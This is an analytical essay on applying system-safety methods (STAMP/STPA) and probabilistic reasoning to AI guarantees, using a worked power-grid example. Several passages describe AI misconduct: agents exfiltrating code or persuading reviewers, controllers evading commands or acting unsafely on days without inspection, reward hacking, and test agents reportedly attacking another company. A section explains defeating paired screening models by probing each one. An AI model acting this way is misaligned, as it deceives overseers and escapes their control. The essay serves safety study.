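In the early 2000s Leveson proposed a different account of accidents, the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP). Under STAMP, an accident happens when the controls on a system fail to keep it within its safety constraints. This can happen because a component fails or because working components interact badly. Safety is therefore a property of the whole system. For example, nobody can tell whether a 60-megawatt battery is safe for a grid without knowing what else is connected.

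A controller in this model can be a program, a person or an organisation. It sends commands, receives feedback and has a process model, its picture of what it controls. Many accidents happen because that picture is wrong. The Warsaw pilots knew they were on the ground, but the software's process model still had the plane in the air. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes the opposite error, in a spacecraft lander whose legs vibrate as they unfold. The vibration sets off the touchdown signal, so the computer changes its process model to "on the ground" and disables the thrusters while the craft is still falling.

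The world model in an AI guarantee is a process model written as mathematics. STAMP adds that the people around the AI have process models too. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) lists what any controller needs: a goal that includes the safety constraints, the power to affect the process, a way to observe it and a model of it. A human who supervises an AI system also needs a model of how the AI behaves. Even if the equations for a power grid were perfect, the engineer on duty could be wrong about what the AI will do next, and the proof would not cover that error.

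### The four steps on the grid

STAMP is a theory of why accidents happen, and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the procedure for applying it to a design. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out the procedure's four steps for people working on real projects. The AI-controlled grid can illustrate each step.

The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the grid, the losses might be deaths and injuries, damaged equipment and customers without power. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss when conditions around the system are unfavourable, for example:

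- The frequency is outside 49.8 to 50.2 hertz.
- The voltage is outside its limits somewhere on the network.
- The grid has too little reserve to survive the loss of its largest power station.

Running a grid with too little reserve is a hazard even if no harm follows for weeks, because the operator can control reserves but not lightning. Each hazard can be restated as a constraint, such as "the grid must always keep enough reserve to survive the loss of its largest power station". The frequency guarantee doesn't cover the voltage hazard. A team that started from customers losing power would have had a good chance of noticing that hazard, though it is easy to name after the blackout in Spain and Portugal.

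The second step is to draw the control structure. At the top, a regulator sets rules for the grid company. The company's managers set policy for the control room, where engineers supervise the AI system and can hand over to the backup controller. The AI sends commands to the power stations, the batteries and the wind farm. Meter readings, alarms and incident reports travel back up. A separate team maintains the world model and runs the verifier. This team is also a controller, because the AI may operate only with its approval.

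In the third step, the analysts take each command in the diagram and look for four ways in which it could be unsafe:

| Problem | AI orders a battery to discharge | Engineers switch to the backup controller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not given | A power station drops out and the battery stays idle | The grid leaves the range of the world model and the AI stays in charge |
| Wrongly given | The grid already has a surplus, so the frequency rises further | The backup has lost its sensor readings |
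| Mistimed | The order arrives after the frequency has left its limits | The switch comes too late for the backup to recover the grid |
| Wrongly prolonged or cut short | The battery runs empty and has nothing left for the next fault | The AI returns before anyone has corrected the model |

In the fourth step, analysts work out how each unsafe command could come about and why a safe one might have no effect. In the earlier example, conventional plants supply 800 of the 1,000 megawatts demanded, the wind farm adds between 150 and 260, and the world model includes a 60-megawatt battery. Last week, technicians found worn cells and limited the battery to 40 megawatts. They told the contracts department, as their procedure required, but nobody there had a reason to tell the modelling team. The battery's live feed shows how full it is but not how much power it can absorb, so the world model still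 uses the old limit. When the wind farm produces 255 megawatts, the surplus is 55, the battery absorbs 40, and the remaining 15 push the frequency up.

The unsafe action was the AI's failure to give a command. With a 40-megawatt battery, it should have raised the conventional plants to 810 megawatts and capped the wind farm at 230, which would have kept any surplus or shortfall within 40 megawatts. The technicians followed their procedure, the AI chose an approved plan and the proof was valid for the battery it described, so nothing was broken in the usual sense. In the terms used for guarantees, this is an exceedance.

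The resulting constraint is that the AI must not rely on more power than the battery can deliver at that moment. To enforce it, the battery's owner has to report its maximum power, and the modelling team's approval has to lapse when that figure changes. The analysts would also want the AI to plan without the battery when no figure arrives, capping the wind farm at 150 megawatts and running the plants at 850. A monitor that compared the frequency with the model's predictions would also have detected the mismatch, but only after the surplus had begun.

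### What analysts have found in AI systems

Dobbe's chapter brings this way of thinking to AI through seven lessons from Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*. In brief:

1. Reliable components are neither necessary nor sufficient for a safe system.
2. Accidents involve the whole system of people and technology, and a simple chain of events cannot describe them.
3. Probabilities may not be the best way to understand or communicate risk.
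4. Operators' errors are products of the environment they work in.
5. Reliable software is not necessarily safe.
6. Systems tend to drift towards higher risk, and managers can predict and detect the drift.
7. Blame gets in the way of learning from accidents.

The fifth lesson matters most for guarantees. Leveson wrote in 2012 that nearly all the serious accidents involving software in the previous twenty years came from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. A verifier checks a system against its requirements, so if she is right, proofs would have prevented few of those accidents. Writing the specification in mathematics might have exposed some of the flaws earlier, though, because it forces people to decide exactly what they want.

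Dobbe illustrates the fourth lesson with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The driver, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, was looking at her phone. American investigators named her role as the probable cause, but they also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and a lack of measures against the inattention that automation encourages. The case counts against any AI guarantee that assumes a human will step in. Dobbe's chapter argues from cases like this and does not test the lessons on a new system. He also warns that it would be naive to expect the lessons to carry over easily, because AI systems are so flexible that people struggle to write good process models for them.

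Rismani and colleagues applied the full method to three systems: one that predicts sepsis in premature babies, one that adjusts insulin doses for people with diabetes, and one that turns text into images for storyboards. The lead author consulted the developers of the two medical systems, and for the image generators she held eight interviews and a workshop with fifteen participants. She then drew three control diagrams for each system. The method's four steps needed only small changes, mainly a wider list of losses that included privacy and creativity. Missing feedback between teams was a common cause of trouble in all three cases, similar to the cause of the stale battery figure on the grid. For instance, the developers of an image generator often train it on data that another group collected earlier, and no channel connects the two groups.

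Later work deals with AI agents inside AI companies, where the possible losses are larger. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, examined a published sketch of the safeguards around an agent that helps with research but that its developers do not fully trust. He focused on the risk that the agent sends confidential code outside the company, and traced four unsafe commands to their causes. In one scenario, staff notice an attempt but delay the shutdown because the project is urgent and the security team lacks the authority to insist. In another, the agent persuades a human reviewer to approve something harmful. Tests of the model alone would not reveal who has the authority to order a shutdown. Mylius does not claim that only STPA could have found these causes, and he notes that the original sketch was never meant to be complete.

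In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) built a model of a generic AI company from public documents and asked how its staff could lose control of an AI coding agent. They decided against fault trees, which are used to find a failed part and a clear triggering event, because a gradual loss of control may have neither. They used STPA with two related methods. One compares an organisation's published plans with what a complete control structure would need, and the other identifies problems that can build up while everyone works normally.

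The comparison with published plans revealed about 50 gaps. The plans named no person or team responsible for four important tasks, including assessing catastrophic risk, and they gave somebody the authority to expand an AI system's deployment but nobody the authority to reduce it. Companies may well have filled these gaps internally. STPA also identified late commands, where somebody stops the agent only after the harm has happened because the decision took too long or the warning sat in a queue. The third method showed how safeguards can weaken together. If managers loosen permissions, review rules and alarm thresholds under the same pressure to work faster, several safeguards that look independent will miss the same problems. A new model can also replace an old one overnight while the monitoring is still calibrated to the old one, which is another example of a stale process model.

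These studies show that analysts can use STPA on AI to produce plausible and fairly specific scenarios, but not how often those scenarios occur. Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data and used language models to suggest many of the candidate scenarios. In none of the three studies did a second team analyze the same system with an older method, so nobody knows how much an experienced engineer would have found without STPA.

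### Whether safety analysis already includes security

Leveson defines an accident as any undesired and unplanned event that causes a loss, including a loss someone causes on purpose. Leveson (2020) argues for a single analysis of safety and security because losing electricity harms a customer just as much whether the cause is an attack or a mistake. A company can also list the few losses it cannot accept more easily than the endless possible attackers and tricks, and its designers can change their own system but not the attackers. STPA-Sec, the security version of her method STPA, therefore keeps the same steps and adds deliberate causes when analysts look for scenarios.

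In the battery example, an intruder who blocks the report of the battery's maximum power causes the same hazard as a broken cable, and the rule about planning without the battery handles both. But an intruder could also forge a report of 60 megawatts that arrives on time and looks normal, so the rule would never apply. The engineers need a way to authenticate the report and somebody who knows how people defeat authentication.

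Leveson's evidence for the combined approach includes an American defence programme that had used STPA before the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers hid malicious code in updates to widely used network software. She reports that the analysis had found vulnerabilities the attackers later exploited, and that the programme escaped the attack. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one programme, and how much it shows depends on how many comparable programmes escaped without STPA.

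Khlaaf reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. She defines safety as protecting the surroundings from the system, and security as protecting the system from its surroundings. Threat modelling, or working out what attackers might do, serves security, and she considers it unsuited to measuring the harm an AI system might do. The scoring schemes that come with it rate the severity of vulnerabilities, and critics have found the scores subjective. She also objects to AI developers using "red teaming" to mean searching a model for harmful outputs, which she would call stress testing. In computer security, a red team tests whether an organisation can detect and resist an attack.

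Khlaaf would keep threat modelling but place it inside a wider safety assessment, since a threat can be one kind of hazard. This approach is called security-informed safety. The assessment would start from an operational design domain, a term from self-driving cars for the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. This is close to the design basis of a guarantee. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design for particular requirements and have no procedure for certifying vehicles in general. Similarly, Khlaaf thinks nobody can assess the safety of a general-purpose AI model until somebody says what it is for. Guarantees for one grid or one laboratory fit this advice well.

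Khlaaf is right that a threat model covers too little. Security engineers could protect every computer in the control room and never ask whether the AI, working as intended, leaves too little reserve. The claim that safety analysis can absorb security is less convincing about method. *SAFE and Secure* describes a hazard analysis that covers both fields, but it borrows a model of the adversary that security researchers had long used. Mylius likewise began with a list of hazards from a threat model that he took as given. His results include the persuaded reviewer because he started from an agent that might try to deceive people. A safety assessment can include an adversary, but only if the analyst thinks of one.

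The distinction between outward and inward protection also blurs when the AI is the possible opponent. An agent that works around its own safeguards is both part of the system Khlaaf would protect and the source of the harm.

### No numbers, and results that depend on the analyst

STPA produces a list of scenarios and constraints but no probabilities, and an AI guarantee of the form P(harm) ≤ p needs a probability. Mylius replies that experts' judgement may be the best available when there is little data and no precedent. Carlucci and colleagues refuse to rank their findings because any ranking from public documents would look more exact than it was. Both positions are honest, but a company with 50 gaps and the money to close ten still has to choose among them, and a regulator still needs to know how large a risk is to decide whether it is acceptable. In the grid example, STPA could lead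 the modelling team to include voltage and the battery's current limit, but the team would still need the verifier, and data on wind and equipment, to arrive at the figure of one in 100,000.

Results also depend on who does the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues say that other analysts with the same documents would probably draw different control structures and find different hazards. Rismani and colleagues say that analysts' values also affect the results. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, says that people need practice with a qualified instructor to become proficient. The last step, building scenarios, seems to be the hardest. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal procedure for it, partly because newcomers get stuck there and partly so that reviewers can check a set of scenarios for gaps.

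This is awkward for Leveson's case against risk assessment, which rested partly on results that differed by a factor of a thousand or more. Two lists of scenarios may disagree just as badly, but they are harder to compare than two numbers, so the disagreement can go unmeasured.

She says that in hundreds of evaluations and comparisons with traditional methods, STPA always found more critical requirements or design flaws, and that it took orders of magnitude less effort in all those that measured effort. Such uniform results call for caution, particularly when the method's inventor is summarising them. The usual measure also favours STPA, because FMEA looks for failing components and will tend to score lower on a count that includes flawed requirements and bad interactions. A longer list is worth having if the extra items are real and serious, but showing that takes a record of later accidents,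 or a comparison in which independent judges rate the findings without knowing which method produced them.

The Google pilot that Mylius cites is a little closer to a test of usefulness. Two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service, and by the write-up's estimate, an earlier analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a good result for a small effort, but Thomas, who helped develop STPA, co-authored the write-up, and it is easier to recognise the cause of an incident after it has happened.

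### Systems more capable than their controllers

A battery ordered to discharge will either discharge or break down, but a capable AI agent might look for a way to appear to follow an order without following it. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that the method they used to study normal work leaves out this possibility. The method assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions, and an agent that deliberately adapted to escape monitoring would violate that assumption.

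STPA copes better because its fourth step also covers correct commands that the system carries out badly or not at all. An analyst can therefore list "the AI evades the command" as a scenario and derive a constraint from it, though the analysis does not show whether anyone can enforce that constraint. In Mylius's example, the company could add a second reviewer or rotate the reviewers so that the agent cannot build a relationship with one of them. These measures are sensible against an agent about as persuasive as a person, but if the agent is much more persuasive, the second reviewer may be no harder to convince than the first. The diagram would look the same in both cases.

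None of the three systems that Rismani and colleagues studied was an autonomous agent, so their results do not settle how well the method would work on one. The results suggest a more modest use for the method, mapping where people do and do not have control over an AI system. Dobbe similarly hopes that system safety can help people decide whether to use AI at all. If the map of the grid showed that neither an engineer nor the backup could take over from the AI before the frequency collapsed, the company would have a strong reason not to connect the AI.

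## Errors that occur by chance and errors that are searched for

To rely on a guarantee of the form "if the world model holds, then P(harm) ≤ p", a grid operator also needs to know how likely the model is to be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a formula for this in a footnote. Suppose a verifier has proved a policy safe for the next *n* steps, and the operator has reason to believe that the world model is wrong with probability at most *e* at each step. The policy should then be safe in reality with probability at least

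*(1 − e)ⁿ*

The formula multiplies together the chances that the model is right at each step. If the AI system sends the grid a new command every 3.6 seconds, it takes 1,000 steps in an hour. With *e* at one in a million, the model stays right for the whole hour with probability 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.999, which leaves about a 0.1 per cent chance of a model error.

This is small, but the model would contribute a hundred times the one in 100,000 risk of harm that the frequency guarantee allowed. To bring its share down to one in 100,000, *e* would have to be one in 100 million. The bound also weakens over time, falling to 97.6 per cent for a day and 0.016 per cent for a year, which is practically no assurance. The real record could be much better, since many model errors do no harm.

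The chance of at least one error in an hour cannot exceed the sum of the 1,000 separate chances, which is 0.1 per cent. This limit holds even if errors at different steps are not independent, as when a model that is wrong now is probably still wrong four seconds later. A more serious weakness of the formula is that it treats *e* as a property of the model alone, when *e* also depends on which policy the AI follows.

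### Choosing among 10,000 policies

Suppose the AI considers 10,000 policies for the next hour. The verifier approves all of them, and each independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of taking the grid into a state where the model is wrong. A policy picked at random is as safe as the formula implies. But on average ten of the 10,000 policies lead to such a state, and the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.99995.

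The controller searches for the cheapest policy instead of picking one at random. If a model error always makes a policy look cheapest, the risk of choosing a flawed policy rises from 0.1 per cent to nearly 100 per cent, although nobody has changed the model or made a mistake in the proof.

Real errors would rarely line up with cost so neatly. Suppose exactly ten of the 10,000 policies are flawed, and vary how much likelier each one is than a sound policy to look cheapest:

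| Chance of looking cheapest, compared with a sound policy | Chance that the controller picks a flawed policy |
| --- | --- |
| The same | 0.1% |
| 10 times | 1.0% |
| 100 times | 9.1% |
| 1,000 times | 50% |

Selection can also help if the errors make flawed policies look expensive, since the controller will then avoid those policies. On a grid, though, selection seems more likely to do harm, because skipping a precaution saves money.

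The figure of 0.99995 also depends on the policies being independent. If all 10,000 rely on the same battery reading, they are right or wrong together, and the chance that any of them is flawed stays at 0.1 per cent. If they fall into 50 groups that share their errors, the chance is 4.9 per cent. The policies an AI considers for one grid would probably have a lot in common, but a more inventive AI would consider more varied ones.

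Selection weakens tests as well as proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues reason that a self-driving car that covers a million miles without help from its test driver probably fails less than once in a million miles. But a car that fails an average of three times per million miles still has a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record. If a developer tests 100 versions that are all this bad, there is a 99.4 per cent chance that at least one will pass, and the developer will naturally want to release that one.

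The 2024 paper comes close to this point when it discusses specifications. It cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being good once people aim for it, and warns that a rough stand-in for "harm" may fail when a strong optimiser works against it. The same reasoning applies to a world model. The paper also requires that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that it has no reason to keep optimising. A controller that took the first approved policy it found would be back near 0.1 per cent, but a grid company buys an AI system largely to find cheaper policies than its engineers can.

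*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a stricter measure against an AI that hides dangerous effects in solutions that pass verification. The verifier would also require a proof that the solution is the only correct one, so the AI could only give that solution or decline, and would have no alternatives to select from. But few grid problems have only one acceptable answer, and a specification that created one by asking for the cheapest safe policy would reintroduce selection.

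### A bound for the policy that the AI selects

The formula still works if *e* bounds the error for the policy the controller actually selects. An engineer could establish this by finding a bound that holds for every available policy at once. To keep the chance that any of 10,000 policies is flawed to 0.1 per cent without assuming independence, the engineer would have to keep each policy's chance to at most one in ten million, or one in ten billion per step. A capable system may have far more than 10,000 policies to choose from, so this approach soon becomes impractical unless the engineer can show that some kinds of error cannot happen at all.

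The alternative is to test the selected policy on evidence that was not used to select it. To be 95 per cent confident that the chance of a model error is below 0.1 per cent per hour, the operator would need about 3,000 hours without an error, or four months of operation under constant conditions. This is feasible for a controller that changes once a year but not for one that makes a new plan every hour. If the policy fails and the developers keep submitting others until one passes, they are using the test evidence to select a policy.

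### Two safeguards instead of one

Engineers often add a second safeguard when they cannot perfect the first. Dalrymple and colleagues give the standard calculation. If each of two redundant components fails at most once in *n* occasions, and the failures are independent, they fail together at most once in *n*². They suggest applying this to a car that detects objects with several kinds of sensor, or to a group of AI models that screen for malicious inputs. If each of two screening models independently misses one malicious input in 100, the pair misses one in 10,000.

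A shared cause of failure removes much of this benefit, as it did for the two batteries that ran the same software. Suppose the two screening models learned from similar data, so that half of the inputs that fool the first also fool the second. The pair then misses one in 200, only twice as good as one model alone.

Even if the pair's errors are independent, an opponent can defeat it by submitting variations until one gets through. If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of success, 10,000 attempts give him a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and 50,000 give him over 99 per cent. He may need far fewer if he can see which model rejected each input. He can then look for a trick that gets past one model, which takes about 100 attempts, and then for a trick that gets past the other, which takes about 100 more. If the two tricks work together in one input, he has needed only about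 200 attempts, because he could solve each part separately, as the timing attack did with the letters of a password. An operator can make this harder by limiting attempts and hiding which model rejected the input.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend several layers of protection. In the comments on the response, one researcher who works on guaranteed safe AI compares the approach to slices of Swiss cheese, and says what matters is how fast people can add slices and how uncorrelated the slices are. This is a sensible test, but a low correlation measured on ordinary inputs may be a poor guide to the correlation on inputs an opponent would choose.

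### Whether an attack has a probability

Probabilistic risk assessment needs a probability for each event that could start an accident. Analysts in the United States had to decide whether attacks could have such probabilities after 11 September 2001, when the government merged 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). National laboratories proposed the methods they knew from nuclear reactors, and DHS came to rely on a product of three factors:

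*Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence*

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the damage if it does. In 2010 Ezell and four co-authors defended analyzing risk in these terms. They argued that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, so the probability of an attack is the same kind of probability as that of a natural disaster or a machine failure.

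In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) objected that the formula ignores correlations among its factors, and that assigning probabilities directly to an intelligent opponent's actions can produce mistaken estimates. He preferred models in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses a defence accordingly.

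Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, answered Ezell with invented examples. In one, experts rank five attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who understands the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they may be too hard. He picks the middle one, which makes the ranking wrong. In another, an attacker who doesn't know what will work tries whatever the experts consider most likely to succeed, so any ranking, even a random one, would come true.

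The problem remains if the attacker never sees the analysis. Brown and Cox imagine two attack plans, A with a 30 per cent chance of success and B with 60 per cent. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can concentrate on one plan, which cuts the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or protect partly against both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000. An attacker who knows only these percentages will choose B, so the defender should concentrate on B. But if the attacker can first find out whether B will work, he will switch to A whenever it won't. Protecting partly against both then saves more lives on average than concentrating on B, 576,000 compared with 540,000.

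Their figures also allow a comparison of expected deaths under each defence:

| What the attacker can find out first | Defender concentrates on B | Defender protects against both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether A and B will each work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The last row follows the paper in assuming that an attacker who finds that both plans will work chooses A.

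A defender who reasons by expected value weights the rows by their probabilities. If only the first two rows are possible, he should concentrate on B unless the chance that the attacker can do the research is above 62.5 per cent. A defender who reasons by worst case compares the largest number in each column and chooses the column where it is smaller. He therefore protects against both, without having to estimate the chance that the attacker can do the research. But if the attacker turns out to know nothing useful, expected deaths are 60,000 higher than they had to be. Brown and Cox recommend the worst-case rule when the defender knows only a range for the attacker's probabilities.

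Brown and Cox disagree with Ezell less than they first seem to. They use probabilities throughout their example, and they accept that an analyst can model what an attacker might learn, for instance with a decision tree. They object to replacing such a model with a single "probability of attack". Ezell's principle still holds in that a defender can always form some belief about what the attacker knows, but the defender may have little evidence for that belief, and past attacks can be misleading evidence.

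Brown and Cox use invented records to show how past success rates can mislead a defender. Attacks of type A succeeded 46 per cent of the time and those of type B only 11 per cent, so the defender strengthens his defences against A. He doesn't know that elite attackers carried out 1,000 of the 1,100 type A attacks but only 11 of the 1,011 type B attacks. Elite attackers succeeded in 50 per cent of their A attacks and 91 per cent of their B attacks, and ordinary attackers in 5 and 10 per cent. Type B was about twice as likely to succeed for either group, so a defence that pushes attackers from A to B roughly doubles their success rate. In a reply to Ezell, Brown and Cox argue that asking analysts to allow for what terrorists know may be "worse than useless" when the terrorists know things that the analysts don't.

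People can upset an estimate in this way without being enemies. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that drivers who get used to self-driving cars might become more aggressive around them, so the cars' earlier safety record might no longer apply.

An AI guarantee could have the same effect on an intruder. Dalrymple and colleagues consider it a benefit that regulators and the public can read and challenge the assumptions behind a guarantee. But an intruder who reads that the grid's model covers the loss of any one large component, but not of two together, knows to disable two at once. The operator may have good data on how often lightning disables two lines at once, but can't use those data to estimate how often an intruder will. Secrecy would help only a little, since the attacker in the worked example never sees the defender's analysis.

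### Opponents inside the model and effects outside it

A sound overapproximation, a model that allows for everything that can really happen, avoids the dispute because it needs no probability of attack. The cautious modeller allowed the wind farm to produce anything from 150 to 260 megawatts and chose a battery that could cope with the whole range. An intruder might take over the wind farm's controls and choose the worst possible output at the worst possible moment. As long as he cannot push the output outside that range, the proof still holds, because it already covers everything he can do.

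Soundness also addresses the selection problem. If the range contains every output, an optimiser can't find an error there, however many policies it considers. This is probably the best argument for guaranteed safe AI over methods that measure average error. But it applies only to quantities that the model includes.

Suppose the grid's world model includes the battery's power but not its temperature. The AI finds it can save money by rapidly switching the battery between charging and discharging. Every command stays within the battery's 60-megawatt limit, so the verifier approves the plan, but the switching heats the battery until its protective system disconnects it. A wider range for the wind farm would not have prevented the disconnection.

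The modeller could leave out temperature and instead allow the battery to disconnect at any moment for any reason. The proof would then cover overheating along with causes that nobody has thought of. A model can therefore leave out a cause as long as it allows for every effect that cause could have on the quantities in the specification. This is easier than listing every possible attack, but she still has to realise that the battery might disconnect, and a grid that can survive losing it at any moment costs more to run. The proof would still not cover injuries from the heat, because the specification covers only frequency.

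Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 paper, accepted a version of this limit in the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. He wrote that security proofs need a model of the adversary. Proofs about the software are enough if the adversary can attack only through the intended digital channels, but physical attacks require models of the device and proofs beyond today's common practice. The 2024 paper notes that attackers have compromised some formally verified systems through the physical properties of their hardware.

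Omohundro also showed that a designer can sometimes reduce what a proof has to model. Critics had ridiculed the idea of a DNA synthesiser that proves each sequence harmless to humans. He replied that the machine need only refuse any sequence not on a list that a biosafety board had approved. The proof then relies on the board's judgement and a model of the machine that covers the ways someone might tamper with it, rather than on a theory of disease. This seems to put a verifier in a much better position.

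### Proofs about simplified worlds

Critics doubt that engineers can build adequate models for most of the systems that matter. Andrew Dickson argues in an essay that any proof will concern only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. He points to the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Its engineers had a guarantee that the software would run as designed, but it did not cover the physical landing or a short circuit in the computer. Dickson also thinks that a prover would need very detailed data on the starting conditions, and that a guarantee could cover only a short time at best. He would be happier if proponents claimed only rough estimates of failure rates.

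Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software with random inputs, makes a related objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says difficulties arise in every gap between the properties people want, the specification, the program that implements it and the real world. He thinks a world model only moves the difficulty, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather spend the time directly on threat modelling.

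Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 paper, wrote the response to these critics. Her main answer is that a model needs to be sound but not exact. This deals well with the point about starting conditions, because an engineer can begin from a range of starting values instead of a precise reading. She also argues that a model can often skip the fine detail. For example, Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation where the contact between the ball and the soft rubber was the hardest part to get right. The engineers approximated that contact with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to win matches against people.

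Ammann acknowledges that there is no certified limit on the springs' error, so the robot is evidence that simple models can perform well but not that they are sound. Its success also depends on the opponents, since ordinary players test it only on the shots they usually make. Someone with a copy of the simulation could search for the spins at which three springs behave least like rubber and play those every time.

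In her reply, she also accepts that engineers may be able to verify a policy only for a short time, but thinks that such guarantees could still be very useful. Under the (1 − e)ⁿ bound, an hour's guarantee is much stronger than a year's, but an operator who renews it every hour with the same *e* faces a 0.1 per cent chance of a model error 8,760 times a year, or almost nine expected errors. Renewal reduces the yearly risk only if each new verification uses fresh information about the grid.

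### Whether a monitor concedes the point

To handle the remaining errors, Ammann would rely on a runtime monitor that hands control to a backup when the data stop matching the model's predictions. In the black-box simplex architecture, one design she describes, the backup also takes over as soon as the verifier finds that two more steps by the AI could leave the grid unrecoverable.

The verifier's check uses a world model too. In the earlier example, the model assumed the battery could supply 60 megawatts when it could supply only 40. If the backup also counts on 60, the same error makes both the AI's plan and the backup fail, so the two safeguards are far from independent. A backup that assumed no battery at all would avoid this particular common cause of failure, but it would take over earlier and more often.

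A critic who had attended the workshop where the 2024 paper took shape replied to Ammann that he supported runtime monitoring, but that it would be "entirely pointless" for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. He also called it risible to claim that useful sound overapproximations are feasible.

His remark about monitoring would be decisive against an unconditional guarantee, and the name "guaranteed safe AI" does suggest one. It is less damaging to a model-relative guarantee, which has an "if" at the front. A proof cannot show that the "if" is true, so checking it during operation is reasonable. The need for a monitor does concede that nobody knows *e* to be zero, and this changes the number that an operator should publish:

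*P(harm) ≤ p + P(model wrong) × P(rescue fails, if the model is wrong)*

Suppose the frequency guarantee's *p* is one in 100,000, the chance of a model error is 0.1 per cent, and the monitor and backup rescue the grid nine times out of ten. The total chance of failure is then 11 in 100,000, and the proof covers only one of those 11. The other ten depend on estimates of how often the model is wrong and how often the rescue works, which engineers would have to get largely from testing and experience. Dickson would probably call the total an estimate, and he would be right. The proof is still useful because it removes one source of failure and identifies the assumptions that engineers need to monitor.

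Selection can also affect the monitor. Suppose the monitor would catch nine of the ten flawed policies in time. Whenever it catches one, the backup takes over and runs the grid at a higher cost. A controller that learns from its costs over many hours will come to avoid those nine policies and keep the tenth, so the nine-in-ten rescue rate will no longer apply to the policies it uses.

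## Whether an AI system behaves like nature or like an opponent

The controller that kept the tenth flawed policy had no information about the monitor. It responded only to penalties, and the monitor had penalized the other nine policies. An intruder could pick the same policy deliberately, and so could an AI system that had worked out what the monitor measures. The damage to the grid would be the same in each case, but the operator would have to guard against it differently.

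All of these are adversarial search, since each process tries many options and ends up with one where a safeguard fails. They are easy to confuse, and tracing one flaw through each of them helps tell them apart. In this example, the world model leaves out the battery's temperature, so the verifier approves rapid switching that overheats the battery.

An outsider attacks the system from outside it. He might send the controller false electricity prices that make rapid switching look profitable.

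The controller optimises without intent, and there is no attacker. It searches for cheap plans and selects rapid switching because the flawed model rates it as cheap and safe.

An agent that models the safeguard on its behavior uses that information when it acts. Suppose engineers read the battery's temperature log every Monday, and the controller receives the maintenance calendar as an input. The controller then switches the battery rapidly on the other six days.

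A controller that only minimises penalties could fall into the same weekly pattern if Monday's inspections led to penalties. To test whether a controller represents the inspection or has only learned that Mondays bring penalties, the engineers could move the inspection to Thursday and enter the change in the calendar. If it represents the inspection, it can be careful on the first Thursday. Otherwise, it will stay careful on Mondays until new penalties teach it to change.

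### Outsiders and the falling cost of attack

Guarantees against outsiders often assume a limit on the attacker's effort. The password argument in Yudkowsky's dialogue, for example, assumed that the attacker would give up within a month. AI is making such assumptions less reliable by reducing the effort that skilled hacking takes.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures models' hacking ability by the length of the tasks they can complete. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) rates each task by how long a human expert would take and estimates the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5,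 exceeded both trends.

If AI models could reliably do ten-hour tasks, two doublings would bring them to 40-hour tasks, or a week of work. That takes 16 months at the older rate and just over nine at the newer one. A security team that ruled out an attack because it needs a week of expert work could therefore be wrong before its next annual review.

AISI warns that its fitted curve is not a forecast. Its suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the suite can hardly measure models this capable. AISI also limits how much text a model can process per task, so its results understate what models can do. In a separate test, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts. But the network had no active defences and the model started with access to it, so the result doesn't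 show how the model would do against a well-defended grid.

Defenders can use AI bug-finders on their own software, but Ammann argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that these tools are just as useful to attackers, while with formally verified software, defenders could no longer have to find flaws before attackers do. This seems right for the flaws that a proof covers. If the wind farm's output stays between 150 and 260 megawatts, the proof about the battery holds however much money an attacker has. But a guarantee that relies on the attacker running out of money gets weaker as attacks get cheaper.

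The outsider can also be an AI system. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company, Hugging Face, according to reports that OpenAI and outside investigators published in August.

### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Goodhart's law, the warning that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target, also applies to the scores used in training. Suppose the grid company scores its controller by counting alarms, and an alarm sounds when the frequency stays outside its limits for five seconds. As long as nobody aims for a low count, fewer alarms mean a steadier grid. But a controller trained to reduce the count can let the frequency stray for four seconds at a time whenever that saves money. The alarm still works as designed, but the company can no longer learn much about the frequency from the count.

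Machine learning researchers call this reward hacking. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how language model evaluations fail, defines it as improving a measured objective by exploiting omissions or artifacts instead of improving the intended outcome.

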